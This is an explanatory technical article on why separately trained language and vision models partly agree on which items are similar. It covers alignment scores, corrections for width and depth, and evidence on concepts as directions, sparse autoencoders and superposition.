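# Concepts as directions, sparse autoencoders, and why language and vision models align

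## The question and the ideas it needs

Cross-modal alignment is agreement between two machine-learning models, one that processes text and one that processes images, about which things resemble each other. It appears even between models whose training had nothing in common. One can test for it by running the captions of a thousand photographs through a language model trained only on text, running the photographs through an image model trained only on pictures, and comparing which items lie close together in each. These groupings overlap well above chance, though far from completely. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued from results like this in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that models converge on one shared representation of the world as they improve. *Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* (2025) reports a similar convergence. The hypothesis also has critics.

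The agreement needs explaining because the obvious causes are missing. *Do Vision and Language Models Share Concepts?* (Li, Kementchedjhieva and colleagues, 2023) points out that the two kinds of model learn from independent data: "The only common source of bias is the world." The paper limits this claim to vision models trained without human labels, since a model trained to sort pictures into named classes has already learned from those classes which pictures people group together. Of the three families of vision model tested, the one trained purely on class labels (ResNet) aligned best with language models. The one trained to fill in hidden patches of a picture (MAE) aligned worst, although its training was the most independent of the three.

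Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026), in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, suggest that models align because each one represents an object as a sum of directions, one for each of the object's attributes. Two models that learn the same attributes would then represent the same objects as similar, even if the models differ in other ways. We need a few definitions to see what this means and how it could be wrong.

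### Representations and similarity

A neural network computes in layers, each of which turns the previous layer's numbers into new ones. The list of numbers that a middle or final layer produces for an input is the network's *representation* of that input. A list of 768 numbers defines a point in 768-dimensional space, or a vector (an arrow from the origin to that point). Most of the reasoning about alignment concerns the angles between these vectors.

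An *embedding model* is built to turn a text into a single vector, and is trained to give texts with similar meanings similar vectors. An *image encoder* turns a picture into a vector. A *language model* predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. It doesn't output a vector for a whole sentence, so researchers have to extract one. Bangachev and colleagues average the token vectors from the layer halfway through the network. Li and colleagues wanted vectors for concepts rather than for single sentences or photographs, so they averaged the vectors of many photographs of one class in vision models, and the vectors of a word across many Wikipedia sentences in language models.

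For two vectors u and v with the same number of coordinates, the *inner product* multiplies them coordinate by coordinate and adds up the results:

⟨u, v⟩ = u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ + … + u_d·v_d

Dividing the inner product by the lengths of both arrows gives the *cosine similarity*. It is 1 when the arrows point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they point in opposite directions. If we first rescale every vector to length 1, as is common, the inner product equals the cosine similarity.

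*Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures* (Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues, 2026) reports cosines for pairs of images and pairs of captions from COCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. Two city photographs had a cosine of 0.96 in an image encoder, but their captions, one about double-decker buses in a street and the other about a building with a spire at night, had a cosine of only 0.44 in a text embedding model. For two photographs of small birds on branches, the cosine was 0.97 for the captions and −0.06 for the images. These are extreme cases, picked to show disagreement. The two cosines differed by more than 0.4 for about 2% of pairs.

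Both cosines in each of these comparisons come from inside one model. Nobody can take the inner product of a caption's vector in the language model Llama-3.2-3B with a photograph's vector in the image encoder DINOv2-Base, since 3,072 coordinates do not pair off with 768. Even with equal numbers of coordinates the result would mean nothing, because the fifth number in one model has no connection with the fifth number in the other. What one can compare is the two tables of similarities. An invented example, small enough to check by hand:

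| | Text model | Image model |
|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | (0.60, 0.80) | (0.13, 0.73, 0.67) |
| Chapel | (1.00, 0.00) | (−0.67, 0.33, 0.67) |
| Tunnel | (0.00, 1.00) | (0.67, 0.67, 0.33) |

No column on the right matches a column on the left. But in both models, up to rounding, the cosine is 0.8 between the bridge and the tunnel, 0.6 between the bridge and the chapel, and 0 between the chapel and the tunnel. The image model's three arrows are the text model's three arrows turned together into a new position in a larger space, which leaves the angles between them unchanged.

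Something like this holds for real models. Li and colleagues used 70% of their concepts to compute the rotation (or reflection) that best maps the image vectors onto the word vectors, then applied it to concepts they had held back. With the best pairs of models, a correct name was among the 100 nearest of some 79,000 candidates about 64% of the time. When they shuffled which vector went with which word, the figure was well below 1%. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) reports an approximate rotation for a different kind of vector, the kind that most increases a model's tendency to produce a given word or predict a given class.

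However, a list of 100 candidate words is a generous target. Li and colleagues themselves describe a neighbourhood of that size as roughly a coarse class of meaning. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) argues that image and text models share only these coarse classes. Both kinds of model group cars with cars, but the image model's closest match to a car may be another car in the same pose, while the language model's may be a caption about the same make. If this is right, the models agree less than the more enthusiastic statements suggest, and an explanation of their agreement should not predict a close match in fine detail.

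### Separately and jointly trained models

Llama-3.2-3B and DINOv2-Base are *separately trained*, meaning that neither was trained on images paired with text. CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, is the best-known example of *joint training*. Its image encoder and text encoder were trained together on captioned pictures. Training moved each image's vector toward the vector of its own caption and away from those of other captions. Both encoders therefore produce vectors in the same space, where the inner product of an image's vector and a sentence's vector is meaningful.

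CLIP's image and text encoders align because they were trained to. The puzzle is why models like Llama and DINOv2 align when nothing in either one's training rewarded it. Li and colleagues therefore keep their CLIP results separate from the rest. The difference is measurable. Huh and colleagues found that CLIP's image encoders align better with language models than encoders trained only on images do, and that this alignment falls after further training on image classification.

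CLIP's training rewards placing an image close to its own caption, but it does not directly reward a match between the similarities among images and the similarities among captions. Gideoni and colleagues measured the typical gap between those two sets of cosines, using the gap between two text models as the unit. The gap was 3.3 units for a separately trained pair and 2.9 for CLIP's own two encoders, which is hardly better. This comparison deserves limited weight, because the gap between CLIP's image encoder and another image encoder, on identical pictures, was 10.9 units. A measure on which two image models differ that much must reflect the general level of a model's cosines as well as which pairs are alike.

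Vision-language models such as LLaVA fall between the two kinds, because they feed pieces of an image into a language model alongside text. *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis* (2024) reports that images and their captions come to have similar representations inside such models, although training rewards only the prediction of the next token. These models still received images and text together, so they can't show whether models trained separately would align. Bangachev and colleagues list Gemma-3-4B among their language models, but according to their own table of training data, it was trained on about 400 billion image tokens, so its agreement with an image encoder is less surprising than Llama's.

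### A chain of four claims

The proposed explanation runs from the things in the world to the neighbours that one measures, in four steps:

1. Objects have few attributes. Out of a very large stock of possible properties, any one thing has a small number.
2. Models encode attributes as directions. A *direction* is an arrow of length 1 in the space of representations, and moving along it strengthens one concept. A representation is then approximately a weighted sum of the directions of the object's attributes. This is the linear representation hypothesis.
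3. Sparse autoencoders can recover those directions. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rebuild a representation from a few active units out of many, and the hope is that each unit, or *feature*, corresponds to an attribute.
4. Shared attributes make shared neighbours. Objects with many attributes in common end up close together, in every model that encodes those attributes.

Bangachev and colleagues illustrate the idea with three objects and three attributes. They adapted the example from Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, who trained sparse autoencoders on Claude 3 Sonnet, a model of the company Anthropic. Among millions of features there was one for the Golden Gate Bridge, one for popular tourist attractions, which responded to the bridge and to the Sistine Chapel among others, and one for transit infrastructure, which responded to bridges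 and tunnels. With 1 for "has the attribute" and 0 for "lacks it", and taking the chapel to be a famous one, the example becomes:

| | Related to the Golden Gate | Tourist attraction | Transit infrastructure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Golden Gate Bridge | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Chapel | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Tunnel | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The inner product of two rows is the number of attributes the two objects share. It is 1 for the bridge and the chapel, 1 for the bridge and the tunnel, and 0 for the chapel and the tunnel. A real table would have thousands of columns, and nearly every entry would be 0. It would also have graded entries, since the Golden Gate feature in Claude 3 Sonnet responds most strongly to the bridge itself and weakly to similar bridges and other monuments. The example illustrates what attributes might look like, but all three features come from a single model, which takes images as well as text,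 so it doesn't show that two separately trained models have the same attributes.

Each of the four claims can fail while the others hold.

Bangachev and colleagues treat each row of zeros and ones in the table as a property of the input alone, the same for every model. But a language model and an image model get different inputs. A photograph of the bridge shows fog, colour and the angle of the sun, and its caption may give none of these. Text can also carry information that images lack. Gideoni and colleagues tested analogies such as "Paris is to France as London is to the UK". Text embedding models ranked the right answer among the top ten in over 75% of cases and image models in under 45%, probably because a country is hard to photograph. Objects might therefore have few attributes in both text and images, but not the same ones.

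The claim about directions could fail because models store some concepts in another form, for instance along a curve. It could also hold only approximately. A model with 768 coordinates has room for only 768 mutually perpendicular directions, so if it encodes more attributes than that, some of their directions must overlap. The usual proposal, *superposition*, is that models use nearly perpendicular directions, which makes objects with nothing in common look slightly similar. The cosine between the chapel and the tunnel would then differ somewhat from zero, by an amount that depends on how each model happened to arrange its directions.

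Sparse autoencoders are a tool for studying the models, separate from the models themselves. If they fail, attributes may still be what makes models agree, but we would lose this evidence for it. The autoencoders of Templeton and colleagues accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the model's representations, so the features may miss up to 35% of it. The features may also be misnamed. *Comments on Anthropic's Scaling Monosemanticity* objects that researchers name features after the examples that activate them most strongly, and that the "Golden Gate Bridge" feature is irrelevant to the bridge most of the time it is active. An autoencoder built to keep only a fixed number of units active will also return a short list of features for any vector, so the short list alone is not evidence that the model built the vector from attributes.

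Two models can agree on every attribute of every object and still give an object different nearest neighbours, because the neighbours also depend on the attributes' weights. Suppose that a text model and an image model both represent the table without error, using perpendicular directions. The text model gives the bridge's attributes the weights 1, 2 and 1, because people mostly write about the bridge as a sight to visit. The bridge then has a cosine of 0.82 with the chapel and 0.41 with the tunnel, so the chapel is nearer. The image model uses the weights 1, 1 and 2, because a bridge looks more like a piece of road than like a church. Its cosines are 0.41 with the chapel and 0.82 with the tunnel, so the tunnel is nearer.

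## How alignment between models is measured, and how much there is

Most scores of cross-modal alignment compare the two models' tables of similarities, because the coordinates of their vectors don't correspond. For a set of captioned photographs, each table records how similar one model's vectors are for every pair of items, and row 12, column 40 refers to the same two items in both tables. The scores differ in how they turn the two tables into one number, and much of the disagreement about how far models align results from that choice.

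### Nearest-neighbour overlap

Most claims of alignment between language and vision models rest on the *nearest-neighbour overlap*, which papers usually call mutual k-nearest neighbours. For each item, list the k most similar items in the text model and the k most similar items in the image model. Count how many items appear on both lists, divide by k, and average over all N items:

overlap = (1/N) · Σᵢ |Tᵢ ∩ Vᵢ| / k

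Here Tᵢ is item i's list in the text model and Vᵢ its list in the image model. An invented example with five items and k = 2, with cosines in brackets:

| Item | Two nearest in the text model | Two nearest in the image model | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge | gallery (0.70), chapel (0.60) | tunnel (0.70), ferry (0.60) | 0 |
| Chapel | gallery (0.80), bridge (0.60) | gallery (0.90), bridge (0.30) | 2 |
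| Tunnel | ferry (0.60), bridge (0.50) | bridge (0.70), gallery (0.50) | 1 |
| Ferry | tunnel (0.60), bridge (0.40) | bridge (0.60), tunnel (0.35) | 2 |
| Gallery | chapel (0.80), bridge (0.70) | chapel (0.90), tunnel (0.50) | 1 |

The lists share 6 neighbours out of a possible 10, so the overlap is 0.6. Two lists of two, drawn from only four other items, will often overlap by accident. If the models were unrelated, each item on one list would appear on the other with probability k/(N − 1), which is also the expected overlap. In the example this is 2/4 = 0.5, so a score of 0.6 is hardly evidence of alignment. For 10 neighbours among 1,000 items, the chance level is about 0.01.

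The score does not reflect the order of an item's neighbours or their exact similarity to it. The ferry counts as a perfect match although the two models put its neighbours in opposite order. The chapel also counts as a perfect match, although its cosine with the bridge is 0.60 in one model and 0.30 in the other.

### Scores that use every pair

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, uses the whole of both tables and the size of every entry. First subtract each model's average vector from all its vectors. Then compute the two tables of inner products, K for the text model and L for the image model, and combine them:

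CKA = Σᵢⱼ KᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √( Σᵢⱼ Kᵢⱼ² · Σᵢⱼ Lᵢⱼ² )

CKA is the cosine similarity between the two tables, with each table treated as one long vector. It is 1 when the tables are proportional and 0 when they are orthogonal. Large entries affect the result most, so CKA mostly reflects the few directions along which the items vary most.

SVCCA (singular vector canonical correlation analysis) compares the two models' vectors directly. It reduces each model's vectors to their main directions of variation, then finds pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the items' positions correlate as strongly as possible. The score is the average of those correlations.

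CKA and SVCCA both depend on how large the similarities or coordinates are. Nearest-neighbour overlap depends only on the order of the similarities, and so does *representational similarity analysis* (RSA) in its usual form, which ranks all pairs of items by distance in each model and correlates the two rankings. A high RSA requires similar rankings even for pairs with no item in common, such as whether a bridge is more unlike a violin than a frog is unlike a cathedral, while a high overlap requires only that each item has mostly the same nearest neighbours in both models.

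### The Platonic representation hypothesis

Huh and colleagues used 1,024 images and captions from Wikipedia to compare language models from three families (BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA) with vision models of several sizes, trained in different ways. They measured the overlap with k = 10. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two networks should match, so they computed the score for every pair of layers and kept the highest. Averaging the vectors of all tokens in a caption gave a clear signal, but the last token's vector alone gave no strong one.

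Language models that predicted text better also aligned better with the vision models, and the relationship was roughly linear. Language models that aligned more closely with the vision model DINOv2 also did better on tests of common sense and school mathematics. Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic representation hypothesis based on these results and similar trends among vision models. It holds that models are converging on a shared statistical model of the reality behind both images and text, and they expect scale to drive this convergence. The name refers to Plato's idea that our sensations are only shadows of an ideal reality.

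Alignment rises steeply, but it reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1. This means that, on average, between one and two of the ten photographs most similar to a given one also had captions among the ten most similar to its caption. The average expected by chance is 0.1. The paper leaves open whether the gap between 0.16 and 1 is noise or a major difference still to be explained.

The evidence also depended on the score. With CKA, Huh and colleagues found only a very weak trend, even between models of the same modality. They argued that CKA is too strict, since it may not matter whether two models agree about the precise similarity of an orange and Bill Gates. The trend grew clearer with scores that counted fewer neighbours and so were closer to the overlap score. Their argument is a reasonable defence of the overlap score, but the hypothesis as worded claims more than this evidence supports,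 because a shared model of reality should include the relation between oranges and Bill Gates. One of the puzzles Bangachev and colleagues raise about the hypothesis is that a model's performance is linked to its alignment only under the overlap score.

### Corrections for width and depth

Two features of this kind of measurement can make models appear aligned when they are not, and both distort the results more as models grow. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) analyzes both and proposes a correction.

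Width, the number of coordinates in a representation, can raise centred kernel alignment (CKA) even between unrelated models. Suppose two models produce unrelated noise, with d₁ and d₂ independent coordinates of variance 1. The true covariance between a coordinate of one and a coordinate of the other is zero, but in a sample of n items the squared covariance averages 1/(n − 1). Over all d₁d₂ pairs of coordinates, the squares add up to d₁d₂/(n − 1) on average. CKA is built on this sum, and after normalisation its chance level for models of width d grows roughly in proportion to d/n. The widest language model in the original comparison has 8,192 coordinates for 1,024 items, a ratio of 8. In simulations with unrelated random vectors, Gröger and colleagues saw raw CKA approach 0.8 at high ratios. The chance level of nearest-neighbour overlap is k/(n − 1), where k is the number of neighbours compared,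 so it doesn't depend on width.

The other source of bias is depth. If one model has 24 layers and the other has 40, there are 960 pairs of layers, and the highest of the 960 scores will be higher than a typical one even if all of them are noise. Deeper models have more pairs to choose from. More capable language models tend to be wider and deeper, so these biases could make alignment appear to increase with capability.

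The correction works by shuffling:

1. Reassign the captions to the photographs at random, which destroys any real correspondence but keeps each model's vectors as they are.
2. Recompute the score exactly as before, including the search for the best pair of layers.
3. Repeat this at least 200 times, and find the threshold τ that only 5% of the shuffled scores exceed.
4. Replace the observed score s by (s − τ)/(1 − τ), or by 0 if s is below τ.

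A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 would become 0.20, and a perfect score would remain 1.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the original comparison with 204 pairs of models. For each score, they computed how strongly it correlates with the capability of the language model, before and after the correction:

| Score | Correlation with capability, raw | Corrected |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
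| CKA with a formula that removes sampling bias | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap, k = 10 | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap, k = 100 | 0.79 | 0.79 |

(The raw 0.86 is compatible with the very weak trend that Huh and colleagues saw under CKA, because a correlation measures how steadily a score rises and says nothing about how far.)

The trend mostly disappeared under CKA and similar scores but remained under neighbour overlap. Gröger and colleagues therefore proposed a weaker "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods, meaning they agree on which items are near each other. They found the same pattern between language models and video models.

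The increase in global agreement with capability vanished, but the agreement itself did not. All 204 pairs of models scored significantly above chance under both kinds of score. The correlation of 0.45 is also not zero, and it depends on which models are selected. The RV coefficient, which is mathematically the same as CKA here, was 0.31 on a subset whose only vision models were DINOv2 models.

Gröger and colleagues add that models agree on which items are neighbours but not on how close those neighbours are. They used a version of CKA that replaces the inner product with exp(−distance²/2σ²), which falls quickly as two items move apart. With σ = 0.1, the corrected alignment fell to about zero. But this σ may be too small to test the claim. Koepke and colleagues report that among the 1,024 Wikipedia images, the average cosine between an image and its nearest neighbour in DINOv2 is about 0.80.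 If the vectors had length 1, as in the original protocol, that is a squared distance of 0.40, and the formula gives the neighbour a weight of e⁻²⁰, or about two billionths. Nearly every image would then have had almost no similarity to any other, leaving hardly any information about neighbours to compare. With σ = 0.5, the same neighbour would get a weight of 0.45, and alignment was significant at that setting. So the models may also agree somewhat on how close neighbours are.

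*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026), a philosophical critique, takes the correction as a sign that the Platonic hypothesis risks mistaking spurious correlation for a shared reality. This worry is fair for the trend under CKA but weaker for the overlap, whose chance level is known and very small.

### From a thousand items to fifteen million

How local a neighbourhood is depends on the collection. Ten neighbours among 1,024 items are the nearest 1%, but in a small, varied collection even these may not be very near. If the collection has only two pictures of cars, any two models that can recognise cars will agree that those pictures are nearest neighbours. Koepke and colleagues tested what happens when closer candidates are available.

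They kept the 1,024 Wikipedia items as the queries and enlarged the pool from which neighbours could come, first to a million items from Wikipedia and then to 15 million from LAION, a collection of captioned images from the web. They removed duplicate captions and near-identical images, which would otherwise have inflated the agreement. As expected, the neighbours became much closer: going from the small pool to the million, the average cosine with the nearest one rose from 0.80 to 0.91 in DINOv2 and from 0.50 to 0.76 in the language model OpenLLaMA-3B. The overlap between these two models fell:

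| Neighbours counted | Pool of 1,024 | Pool of 15 million |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.135 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.058 | 0.001 |

When k instead grew with the pool, always covering the nearest 1%, the overlap stayed about the same. In the largest pool, k was 150,000 neighbours.

A score of 0.008 is still far above chance. With ten neighbours chosen from 15 million, the chance level is below one in a million, so the score is about 12,000 times chance. Koepke and colleagues put the ratio at about 800, which would fit a pool of one million. They reply that the ratio isn't what matters, because identical representations would agree at every scale, and an overlap under 1% is far from that.

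The main check on whether a defect in the score caused the fall was to run the same test on two models of the same modality. With k = 1, OpenLLaMA-3B and the larger OpenLLaMA-13B had an overlap of about 0.6 at every pool size up to a million, and two DINOv2 models stayed between 0.35 and 0.45. Same-modality overlap fell by a factor of two at most, while image-text overlap fell by a factor of fifty. DINOv2 and CLIP's image encoder, a less closely related pair, started with a lower overlap, but it was still much more stable than the image-text overlap. Choosing the best layers afresh for each pool, using other models, or using new captions of about 500 words didn't prevent the fall in image-text overlap. Text-video and text-audio pairs showed the same pattern in pools of up to 100,000.

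These controls are convincing evidence that the original agreement was coarse and didn't extend to fine detail. They don't show that the models share less than before, since adding candidates changes neither model. Koepke and colleagues also raise the objection of coarseness against the Aristotelian hypothesis. Its evidence uses 10 to 100 neighbours among 1,024 items, so the "local" agreement that survived the correction is agreement about the nearest 1% to 10% of items.

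Nearest-neighbour overlap is also flawed when one picture has several captions or one caption has several pictures. With up to 12 generated pictures for each caption, a picture's nearest neighbours are mostly other pictures for the same caption, while the caption's nearest neighbours belong to other scenes. The overlap at k = 10 dropped from 0.119 to 0.012 as pictures were added, but CKA and RSA on the same vectors hardly changed. A tenfold drop in overlap can therefore come entirely from the make-up of the sample. Overlaps from two papers are comparable only if the number of items, the number of neighbours and the pairing of images with captions are the same.

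### Does alignment still grow with capability?

The trend that survived the shuffling correction was found in language models from 2022 and 2023. Koepke and colleagues fitted a line to 19 models from the original study and checked whether it predicts the alignment of 36 newer ones, including Qwen3 and Gemma 3. They report R², which is 1 if the line predicts perfectly, 0 if it predicts no better than the newer models' average alignment, and negative if it predicts worse.

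Whether the old trend continued depends on the measure of capability. R² was 0.30 for HellaSwag, a test of common sense, and 0.49 for predicting Wikipedia text, so the trend partly continued on these measures. For four tests of reasoning and knowledge, R² was between −0.58 and −1.75. Models that scored well above the older ones on these four tests were no better aligned with DINOv2. Even the partial trend disappeared when the researchers used corrected CKA and RSA, or when they evaluated base models and further-trained models (such as those tuned to follow instructions) separately.

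The size of the pool matters here too. Among a million items, the link between capability and alignment disappeared when alignment was measured using each item's 10 nearest neighbors (k = 10), and returned when it was measured using the nearest 1%. Better language models thus seem to improve, up to a point, at the coarse grouping they share with vision models, without getting closer to a vision model's finer distinctions.

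One limitation is that the vision models were always the same four DINOv2 models. If DINOv2 causes the ceiling on alignment, stronger language models alone could not exceed it. Improving the language and vision models together might then still raise alignment, but nobody in this exchange has tested that.

### What captions leave out

A caption such as "Town hall", which occurs over two thousand times in the Wikipedia data, gives a language model very little information about the photograph. This lack of detail could explain some of the missing alignment between language and vision models. Huh and colleagues had already tested this by having a language model condense long descriptions of images to various lengths. Language models aligned better with the vision models when given the longer versions.

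Koepke and colleagues extended the test with captions written by a Gemini model, ranging from one sentence to a thousand words or more. On the 1,024 Wikipedia images, as the captions got longer, the corrected RSA between image and text models rose from 0.48 to 0.64, and the corrected CKA rose from 0.66 to 0.82. The gains levelled off at about 250 words. A corrected CKA of 0.82 is considerable, and it counts against the impression that global agreement was an illusion. Gröger and colleagues used the original short captions, which limited the alignment they could find.

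A fair ceiling for the scores is the agreement between two good vision models given the same pictures. On photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes, pairs of a vision model and a language model reached 83–92% of that ceiling in CKA but only 51–58% in RSA. The difference fits the way the two scores work. When Koepke and colleagues kept only the three main directions of variation in each model, RSA between DINOv2 and OpenLLaMA-3B was 0.75. With all directions included, it fell to 0.55. Two models of the same modality agreed on the remaining directions, so these contain detail rather than noise, and each modality organises that detail consistently but differently from the other.

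When given a long description of each photograph, language models order pictures of the same kind of thing somewhat as vision models do. Koepke and colleagues computed RSA separately inside each ImageNet class, and image-text pairs reached 77–85% of the vision ceiling. That is a larger share than for the ordering of all pairs, and about the same as for the averages of whole classes (0.79 against 0.94 for the weakest vision pair, or 84%). This result fits less well with their view that the models share only coarse classes. The overlap collapses in large pools, but there the task is harder, because it requires picking out the nearest item among millions.

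*Seeing Through Words, Speaking Through Pixels* tested how changes to pictures and captions affect alignment. Changing only a picture's appearance left its alignment with the text largely intact, but removing objects from the picture or scrambling the caption's word order made the alignment collapse. Removing objects is the stronger test, because a scrambled caption is unlike the text a language model normally reads, and its vector may be odd for that reason alone. The paper also found that averaging the vectors of several pictures or captions of the same thing raised the alignment. If averaging mostly cancels what is peculiar to a single picture or caption, this result also suggests that alignment depends on what the pictures show and the captions describe.

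The alignment to be explained is therefore fairly modest. Among a thousand Wikipedia items, a language model and a vision model share one or two of every ten nearest neighbours, compared with 0.1 expected by chance. They agree about the nearest 1% in a pool of any size, but hardly at all about the single nearest item among millions. What the models share must be enough to group items by content, but too little, or weighted too differently, to produce the same order within each group.

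## Are concepts encoded as directions?

Shared attributes can only explain alignment if models really do write objects as sums of attribute directions. Papers that assume this usually cite the linear representation hypothesis. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, counted 612 papers that use the phrase, 447 of them from 2025 alone. But people mean at least four different things by it:

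- *Parallel differences.* The step from the vector for "man" to the vector for "woman" points the same way as the step from "king" to "queen".
- *Probing.* A weighted sum of a representation's coordinates reveals whether a concept is present. Researchers call the list of weights a linear probe.
- *Steering.* Adding a certain vector to a representation changes the model's output with respect to one concept.
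- *Sparse sum.* The whole representation is approximately a weighted sum of the directions of a few concepts.

Most of the evidence is about word differences, probes and steering, whereas the explanation of alignment needs the sparse sum.

### Word pairs, probes and steering vectors

If the steps between word vectors are parallel, king − man + woman should land near queen. One test of word vectors is how often such sums land on the right word. Lee and colleagues report that GloVe, a set of word vectors from 2014, had 75% accuracy on one collection of analogies but under 30% on a larger one, so the result depends a lot on which relations are tested.

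Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, show how parallel differences connect to probing and steering. At its last layer, a language model has a vector λ(x) for the text so far and a vector γ(y) for every word y that could come next. The probability of y is proportional to exp(⟨λ(x), γ(y)⟩). When we compare two words, the constant of proportionality cancels:

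ln [P(queen | x) / P(king | x)] = ⟨λ(x), γ(queen) − γ(king)⟩

If queen − king, woman − man and all similar differences point along one direction, g, then the inner product of λ(x) with g gives the log-odds of the female word over the male word, up to a positive factor that depends on the pair. So g is a linear probe for gender that required no training.

Steering takes a little more. Adding a vector v to λ(x) changes the log-odds for gender in proportion to ⟨v, g⟩, but it also changes the log-odds for every other concept whose direction is not perpendicular to v. A clean steering vector must have a positive inner product with g and an inner product of zero with the directions of all concepts that can vary independently of gender, such as whether the text is in English or French. In general this vector is different from g. Park and colleagues prove that the two coincide if we replace the ordinary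 inner product by one that makes independent concepts perpendicular, which they call the *causal inner product*. They estimate it as

⟨u, v⟩_C = uᵀ Cov(γ)⁻¹ v

where Cov(γ) is the covariance of the word vectors over the whole vocabulary. The steering vector for gender is then Cov(γ)⁻¹g.

They tested this on LLaMA-2-7B with 27 concepts, including plurals, capital cities and translation from English to French. For 26 of them, the difference between the words in one pair aligned with the average difference for the other pairs much better than differences between random words did. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. The direction from French to Spanish, which they computed from single words, also separated passages of French Wikipedia from Spanish ones. When they added the steering vector for gender to the text "Long live the", "queen" became the most likely next word.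 When they increased the vector's strength, "king" dropped out of the top five.

Their evidence that independent concepts are perpendicular under the causal inner product is weaker. The critique *Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models* argues that this orthogonality appears almost everywhere, even where it shouldn't. The survey by Lee and colleagues explains that random vectors in a space with many dimensions are nearly perpendicular anyway, and that rescaling by the covariance can make vectors perpendicular even when the concepts are not independent.

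The theorems cover only the last layer, and only concepts with a natural opposite. *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models* (Park et al.) extends the approach to concepts without an opposite, such as "is an animal", and estimates vectors for more than 900 of them. These concepts are more like the attributes in the explanation of alignment, but the work still concerns individual concepts rather than whole representations.

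### What a sparse sum adds

A model could pass every test so far even if its concepts have little effect on which objects are nearest neighbours. Suppose that all representations have length 1 and that one concept shifts them by 0.1 along a direction in which little else varies. A probe will detect the concept almost perfectly, but sharing it adds only 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 to the inner product of two objects, so the rest of the vector determines which objects are close.

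Training on next-word prediction also doesn't determine the angles between representations. Park and colleagues point out that one can stretch or shear all the word vectors, apply the opposite change to the context vectors, and get exactly the same predictions. This changes the cosines between representations. Suppose a two-dimensional model encodes "tourist attraction" as (1, 0) and "transit infrastructure" as (0, 1). A chapel with only the first attribute and a tunnel with only the second then have a cosine of 0. If a second model encodes transit infrastructure as (0.8, 0.6) instead, the cosine for the same pair is 0.8. Both models encode the attributes as directions, and probes can read them without error in either model. In the second model, a probe with weights (1, −1.33) gives 1 for the chapel and 0 for the tunnel, and a probe with weights (0, 1.67) gives the reverse.

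*The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that the hypothesis is "not one hypothesis but a family", whose members differ in which representations count as equivalent. Someone who treats the two models above as equivalent can make claims about probes but not about cosines, which alignment scores are built from.

The sparse-sum version is a claim about the entire vector. *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) writes it as

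f(x) = z₁(x)·a₁ + z₂(x)·a₂ + … + z_m(x)·a_m

where the a's are directions, the weights z are never negative, and at most k of the m weights differ from zero for any one input. To get from here to alignment, Bangachev and colleagues need more than attributes that are the same for every model. The directions must also be nearly perpendicular, which rules out the second model above, and the part of the vector that the sum misses must be small.

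The directions don't have to match across models. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) report in *Same Concept, Different Directions* that directions can differ between pictures and text even in jointly trained models.

### How many directions fit

The more attributes a space represents, the harder it is to keep their directions nearly perpendicular. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) popularised superposition, in which a model represents more attributes than it has dimensions. This works because few attributes are present at a time. For example, a plane can hold three unit vectors at 120° to each other, one per attribute, so that any two have an inner product of −0.5. An object is represented by the sum of its attributes' vectors, and an attribute is read as present if its vector has a positive inner product with that sum. With one attribute present, the three inner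 products are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. With two present, they are 0.5, 0.5 and −1. The readings are correct in both cases. With all three present, the vectors cancel to zero and the information is lost. Two dimensions can therefore represent three attributes as long as no object has all three.

In many dimensions there is far more room. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, include the standard argument:

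1. Pick m directions at random in d dimensions, setting each coordinate to +1/√d or −1/√d by a coin flip.
2. The inner product of two such directions is an average of d random signs, so it is usually close to zero. The probability that it is larger than μ, in either direction, is at most 2·exp(−dμ²/2).
3. There are m(m − 1)/2 pairs. The expected number of pairs that overlap by more than μ is therefore below m²·exp(−dμ²/2).
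4. If this bound is at most 1, some choice of directions has no such pair. Solving for m, at least exp(dμ²/4) directions fit.

For the 768 coordinates of DINOv2-Base and the 3,072 of Llama-3.2-3B, this guarantees the following:

| Largest cosine allowed | 768 dimensions | 3,072 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (exactly perpendicular) | 768 | 3,072 |
| 0.2 (about 78°) | about 2,200 | about 2 × 10¹³ |
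| 0.3 (about 73°) | about 32 million | about 10³⁰ |

The guarantee doesn't help when the allowed overlap is small. At a cosine of 0.1, it gives only seven directions in 768 dimensions, even though that space has 768 perpendicular ones.

Even overlaps of 0.2 add up when an object has several attributes. If it has k attributes and we read one of them by taking the inner product with its direction, each of the others can distort the reading by up to μ. Making μ smaller than ε/k is enough to keep the total error below ε, but the number of dimensions then has to grow like k²·log m. Garg and colleagues prove that any scheme that reads features linearly needs at least on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) dimensions, so no other arrangement does much better. Adding a threshold after the linear step, as a neural network layer does, hardly reduces the number of dimensions needed.

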